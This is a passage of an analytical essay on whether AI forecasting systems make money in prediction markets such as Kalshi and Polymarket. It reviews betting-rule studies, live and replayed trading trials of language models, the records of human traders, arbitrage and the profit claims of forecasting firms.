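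where *m* is the price she pays. A contract at 55 cents with a forecast of 60% and a month to run scores 9.1%. One at the same price with a forecast of 75% and 300 days to run scores 3.6%, although its edge is four times as large. This favors contracts on this month's best AI model over those on an AGI announcement years away, provided that the short contracts are mispriced often enough to keep her money at work. For most of 2026 they probably weren't, since the leader's price was usually close to a dollar.

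### Testing the betting rules

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* compares betting rules on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which are the same model with different prompts. Each made forecasts for at least 600 settled events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation uses the bid and ask prices of the time and assumes that bets don't move them. Here are the returns for three of the forecasters:

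| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to disagreement | +38.9% | +29.0% | +16.8% |
| In proportion to (*f* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) | +14.6% | +12.2% | +8.2% |
| Equal bets on every contract | +8.6% | +2.2% | +3.8% |
| More on smaller disagreements | −0.3% | −4.6% | −1.8% |
| Only the largest disagreement in each event | +8.8% | −19.3% | −3.5% |
| Kelly, reinvesting all winnings | −100% | −100% | −100% |

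GPT-5.5 illustrates the accuracy formula. With this prompt, it was less accurate than the market, which lowered its return by 15.4 points, but its disagreements with the market added 32.2. Its total return was 16.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 33.3%. Five of the 18 forecasters were clearly more accurate than the market, and with proportional bets all five earned between 26% and 39%. Eight of the other 13 lost money. GPT-5.4 almost exactly broke even, because its disagreements added 64.8 points and its lower accuracy subtracted 65.0.

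The last row doesn't test the Kelly rule correctly. The paper's formula for the share to stake divides the disagreement by 1 − *m* for both Yes and No bets, but the Kelly rule divides by *m* for a No bet. If a Yes contract costs 90 cents and the forecast is 80%, the correct stake on No is 11% of the bankroll, while the paper's formula gives 100%. The simulation also borrows money when the formula gives more than 100%, but the correct rule never calls for borrowing on a single yes-or-no contract. Full Kelly bets on an unreliable forecast are still dangerous, as the earlier example shows, but these total losses aren't good evidence of how dangerous they are.

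The simulated returns would also shrink with larger bets. The paper, which has a co-author who works for Kalshi, also reports a trial of the proportional rule with $200 of real money over 26 days in April and May 2026, using forecasts from Gemini 3. Only 236 of the 396 orders filled, and fees took about a cent per contract. The account gained 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. This record is too short and too uneven to establish an edge.

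They also excluded a Kalshi market on the top AI model of April 2026. Under its published rule, the outcome depended on whether Claude Opus 4.6 was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on April 30. The rule didn't name a ranking, so a forecaster couldn't know exactly which event she was forecasting and couldn't calculate an edge. Later versions of the rule name Arena.

### When proportional bets fail

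Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about proportional bets. Their system, Raven-Agent, had traded on Polymarket, and they replayed its archived forecasts under five betting policies. The forecasts and prices stayed the same, so only the choice and size of bets could change the result. They held each position until it settled, and valued any still open on a fixed date at that day's market price.

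| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| In proportion to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 where the edge is above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Quarter-Kelly on the same trades | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

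Raven's checks reject a trade if the data are old, the model's confidence is low, too few contracts are on offer, or too much money already depends on the same event. They run outside the language model, so the model can't override them. The system also caps each bet and stops making new ones after heavy losses.

The accuracy formula explains why proportional bets could do well in one study and badly in the other. Raven's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If large disagreements with the market price are usually mistakes, *b* is negative, and betting more on them increases the losses. A trader therefore needs a record of how her forecasts compare with prices before she can choose a betting rule.

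One of Raven's archived trades shows how such a mistake can arise. On March 20, 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 65.4% chance that crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month, while Raven estimated 18%. Raven had little news to go on, and its main evidence on the oil price was a note on the market's page that put it above $70. It calculated a full Kelly bet of 72.5% of the bankroll on No and suggested betting a quarter of that. Raven differed from a heavily traded market by 47 points and didn't have a current oil price, so the traders probably had information it lacked.

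The quarter-Kelly result is harder to explain, because quarter-Kelly also bets more on larger edges. The same 42 trades lost 4.7% with equal stakes, so the gain came entirely from bet sizes. Raven's checks may have removed the worst of the large mistakes, or its caps may have limited them. The study didn't test proportional bets on those 42 trades, which would have helped separate the two explanations. A larger replay of 132 trades with $10 stakes returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%, so it is still unclear whether Raven's way of choosing trades makes money.

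## What happened when AI systems traded?

Raven's returns come from a replay of old forecasts, but language models have also traded live with real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost money, with returns between −16.0% and −30.8%.

### Six models on two exchanges

Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, the contracts' rules and a summary of its positions, wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and trade, and nobody overruled its decisions. It couldn't put more than 15% of its account into one market. Its orders had to fill immediately, so it always paid the ask and couldn't wait for a better price.

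On Kalshi, the models chose from 29 series of contracts, including one on the best AI model. From February 9, they also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole site for markets.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.9% | 18 |
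| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0 |

For the four weeks when the models traded on both venues, Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Kalshi figure looks too high, although the gap between the venues is large either way. The average Kalshi account fell 12%, from $8,620 on February 14 to $7,605 on March 9. To lose 22.6% over the four weeks, the accounts would have had to lose another 12% in the first five days.

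The gap is partly because the models traded much less on Polymarket. They made 481 trades there in four weeks and 2,916 on Kalshi in eight, so their weekly rate on Polymarket was about a third as high. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades on Polymarket, which gave it the best return of the six there. The models also lost less per trade on Polymarket, about $1.40 compared with about $4.90 on Kalshi. They may have found better prices because they could choose from all the markets on the site, or they may have placed smaller bets.

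Because of the Kalshi list, the models also ended up in hard markets. Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. In Crosier's study, Kalshi's temperature prices were already more accurate than the best public forecast, so a model that bet on a public forecast was probably using information that traders had already taken into account. With so many weather bets, the results provide very little evidence of how well the models would trade AI contracts.

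Trading costs could explain much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that spreads are often 2 to 5 cents. On a 50-cent contract with a 3-cent spread, a trader pays half the spread plus Kalshi's fee, a total of 3.25 cents or 6.5% of the stake. Five of the models lost between $2.90 and $4.70 per trade. Costs alone would produce losses of that size on trades of about $45 to $73. Grok 4.1 Fast lost $24 per trade, so it probably made larger bets, worse ones or both.

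A high win rate didn't guarantee a better return. GLM-4.7 lost the least although it won fewer than a third of its settled bets, while Grok 4.20 won more than half and lost 20%. Returns also depend on the price of the contracts, so a trader who wins 30% of the time makes money if they cost 20 cents, while one who wins 52% of the time loses money if they cost 60. Zhang and colleagues highlight Grok 4.20's 71.4% win rate on Polymarket, but the account still lost money, and with only 18 trades, that rate must mean 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14.

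Grok 4.20's results also show that a short record can be misleading. On February 6, after 17 days of correct bets on weather and financial markets, its Kalshi account was up 15.5%. On February 11, the account lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets settled against it. The 15% cap applied to each market separately, so it didn't stop the model from making many bets that could lose together.

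Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models from March 6 to 9, with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. These results mean very little, because changes of that size can easily happen by chance in three days. The simulation also filled every order, whereas real orders often failed because nobody was offering contracts at the model's price.

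The live trial tested general-purpose models that traded with basic tools and paid real costs. Each model had only one account, so it is unclear how much of the difference between models was luck. The trial also did not compare the models with a simple strategy, although holding cash would have beaten all six models on Kalshi.

### Replays and sealed forecasts

Replaying a recorded market makes strategies easier to compare, because each one can trade in the same market. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) used recorded order books from four Kalshi events in January 2026. One was about the price of Bitcoin, one was about the temperature in New York, and two were about American football. Each strategy started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes. The simulation charged fees and placed waiting orders behind those already in the book.

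| Strategy | Profit | Contracts traded | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rule (Bollinger Bands) | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3¢ |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2¢ |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3¢ |

GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, lost more than 20 times as much as random trading, but it traded 25 times as many contracts, so its loss per contract was slightly smaller. It had access to prices and its own positions but no news, so it had little basis for a forecast. Its instructions were to trade only with a clear edge, and they included a warning that fees were high.

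The price rule made money without forecasting the events. It compares each price with its average over the last 20 readings, then buys when the price is unusually low and sells when it is unusually high. Almost all of its profit, $64.10, came from the Bitcoin contracts over a day and a half, so the rule may not work elsewhere. The test replays recorded trading, so other traders can't react to the new orders. As in any backtest, a newer model's training data may also include the results.

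*Foresight Arena* tests forecasts without trading. Before a deadline, each AI forecaster publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. It later reveals the forecasts and the number, so anyone can check that they produce the same code. This prevents forecasters from changing their answers after the deadline or copying each other's before it. A company could still enter twenty forecasters and advertise only the best one. The score is the squared error of the market's midpoint price at the deadline minus the forecaster's squared error, so a forecaster that repeats that price scores zero.

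The paper also calculates how many questions such a test needs. If a forecaster typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points, on events with about an even chance of happening, its score on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The test then needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02 in Brier score, and about 1,400 for a lead of 0.01.

The paper's leaderboard puts Claude first, but it comes from a simulation that uses model names as placeholders, so it isn't evidence about any real model. A good score in the live version would show that a forecaster's predictions contained information the price didn't reflect, but not that anyone could have bought enough contracts at that price to make a profit.

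### How human traders do

Most people who trade on Polymarket lose money too. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Of the 2.4 million users, 68.8% had lost money since 2022, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. If each of the six models on Kalshi had a 68.8% chance of losing money, independently of the others, all six would lose about one time in nine. Their results were linked because they made many of the same kinds of bets, which makes six losses even less surprising. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models traded worse than ordinary people.

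PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* cites a Bloomberg count from April 2026 in which almost twice as many accounts had lost at least $1,000 as had made that much. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that such figures are normal for betting and retail trading, and notes that 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015. The Edge Singapore reports no sign that Polymarket's customers do worse than Kalshi's. Polymarket's losses are easier to study because its records are public.

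The top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the gains. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post limit orders and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept the prices on offer. According to a reader's summary of the study, also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), about one in five losing traders would have made money without the cost of trading immediately. The models in Prediction Arena could only trade immediately.

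Losing traders also bet more often on longshots and near-certainties. The bottom 95% of users placed 56% of their trades below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28% of trades by the top 0.1% of earners.

It is less clear how much of the winners' success comes from forecasting. Traders who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next. Even that may be a selection effect, because losing traders tend to quit, which makes the remaining group look more consistent than it is. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

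Press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* describes most of about 1,200 big winners as professionals who made thousands of trades, probably with software. It also says they picked winning bets too often for luck to be a likely explanation. One user made $3 million on more than a million trades about the Oscars, an average of at most $3 per trade. That profit probably came from many small price differences, since someone who knew which film would win Best Picture wouldn't need a million trades.

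A few people make a living trading on prediction markets. Logan Sudeith, a former financial risk analyst, said he made $100,000 in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026). He estimated that he spent about 100 hours a week on it. Software can follow far more markets than he can, even if it forecasts no better.

### Profits from speed and arbitrage

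Automated trading is already common. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* examined 1.65 billion trades up to August 2026 and found that about one wallet in 200 traded at every hour of the day, and that these wallets placed more than 60% of all trades. Software almost certainly runs them, but most of it may not use a language model.

A program can make money by market making, for example by offering to buy a contract at 53 cents and sell it at 55, which earns 2 cents each time it does both. Traders with newer information can wipe out that income, a problem called adverse selection, unless the program cancels its offers quickly when news arrives. An AI forecaster could help by judging which news matters, but a market maker can profit without forecasting better than everyone else.

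Competition limits those profits. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* studied 600 Polymarket markets and found that trading in the median market was as spread out as if 32 market makers had equal shares. In the most concentrated tenth of markets, that number was about eight or fewer. The number could be even lower for a small AI contract. In June 2026, two accounts largely set the price of Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement.

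Arbitrage requires even less forecasting. If only three companies can win and buying one Yes contract on each costs a total of 97 cents, a trader who buys all three makes 3 cents before fees, whichever company wins. According to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*, one study estimated that arbitrage on Polymarket earned $40 million in a year, and the biggest accounts appeared to be bots.

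Arbitrage between venues is riskier because differences in the rules can make both bets lose, as with the contracts on federal AI laws. If a pair of bets costs 95 cents, each bet pays $1 if it wins, and both can't win, a 5% chance of losing both removes the expected profit. Language models could help find such differences, since they can compare thousands of contract rules quickly.

To see how much of a trader's profit comes from forecasting, we can divide it into three parts. Suppose she buys Yes at price *c* when the midpoint is *m*, and an hour later the midpoint is *m*₁. If *y* is the payout, her profit before fees is

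(*m* − *c*) + (*m*₁ − *m*) + (*y* − *m*₁).

For example, a trader buys at 54 cents when the midpoint is 55. An hour later the midpoint is 58, and contracts like this pay 60 cents on average. She earns 1 cent from buying below the midpoint, 3 cents from being early, and 2 cents from knowing something the price still didn't reflect after an hour. Those 2 cents are the clearest sign of forecasting skill. Some of the 3 cents may also come from good forecasts that other traders soon matched, so the one-hour mark only roughly separates speed from forecasting skill.

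### Firms that trade on AI forecasts or sell them

The most impressive profits are companies' own claims. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of Preseen, a forecasting start-up, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a 57,000-fold gain. In the earlier Kelly example, where the trader's 60% forecast was right and each contract cost her 56.7 cents, 100 bets typically made her 24% richer. At that rate, Preseen would have needed about 5,100 bets, or 24 a day. Software could place that many, but the final bets would have been about $150,000 each, far more than most markets could absorb. The gain is therefore possible, but it would probably have required much larger edges at the start, and nobody has published an audit.

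Even the founder didn't expect to repeat the result. He said his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that competitors with similar systems were now going after the rest.

FutureSearch, the company run by Dan Schwarz, publishes more detail. FutureSearch (2026) lists three prediction-market portfolios, each of which started with $100,000.

| Portfolio | Started in 2026 | Return by August 11 | Settled bets won / lost |
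|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | February 26 | +49.8% | 44 / 39 |
| Kalshi, real money | June 9 | +5.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Polymarket, simulated | April 24 | −19.6% | 24 / 21 |

The two simulated portfolios together made about $30,200, of which $26,609 came from one bet. FutureSearch gave the favorite in Seoul's mayoral election an 87% chance of winning when the market gave him 90%, so it bought 29,566 No contracts at 10 cents each. He lost, but by FutureSearch's own forecast the bet had an expected profit of only about $890, so most of the gain was luck. Without that bet, the two portfolios would have gained less than 2%.

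The real-money account is better evidence because it could buy only when someone was willing to sell. But by August 11 it had been open for only two months and had 70 open bets, with none listed as won or lost. Of its $5,910 gain, $3,745 came from changes in the value of contracts it still held. FutureSearch says the account's positions and trades are public on Kalshi, so outsiders can follow it, but this is not an independent audit.

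A few of its winning bets were on AI. FutureSearch gave Claude a 57% chance of being the month's top coding AI, bought 769 Yes contracts at 49 cents, and made $393. Its expected profit was only about $62 before fees, so a win like this is weak evidence of skill.

Stock-market results are even harder to interpret. A FutureSearch founder told Astral Codex Ten in July that the company was beating the stock market by 25%. The company's page shows a simulated portfolio that gained 27.5% in about a year, while the S&P 500 gained 23.5%. The simulated return leaves out commissions and the cost of borrowing shares, although the portfolio took less market risk than the index.

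A rising stock can also make a weak trader look successful. In a two-month simulation in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a system using GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% on Tesla shares, but buying and holding them would have gained 46.9%. Traders in event contracts can't all profit from a rising price, because one trader's gain is another's loss and fees make the average return negative.

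Companies can also earn money from forecasts without trading on them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as makers of specialized forecasters, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. In *Elastics*, Chowdhry (2026) reports that a Warsaw start-up raised $2 million to build AI research and trading tools for individual traders. Sales and investment show demand for such tools, but not that the tools make money for their users.

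In a small market, a forecast can cost more than a trader can expect to earn from it. A FutureSearch forecast cost Astral Codex Ten $8 and took five minutes. In the earlier order-book example, a trader with a correct 60% forecast expected to make $5.84 from all the contracts worth buying, so paying $8 for the forecast would have lost her money on average. A company that runs its own system would pay less, and one forecast might support bets on several contracts.

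Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an AI system can make a sustained profit from forecasting alone. FutureSearch's real account and the $200 trial of proportional betting both made money, but both were small and short. If a system earns an average of 3.3 cents per contract after costs on contracts priced near 50 cents, and its results vary by about 50 cents per contract, it would need around 900 independent bets for its average profit to reach two standard errors above zero. A firm with such a record may keep it private, because publishing its trades would help competitors copy them.
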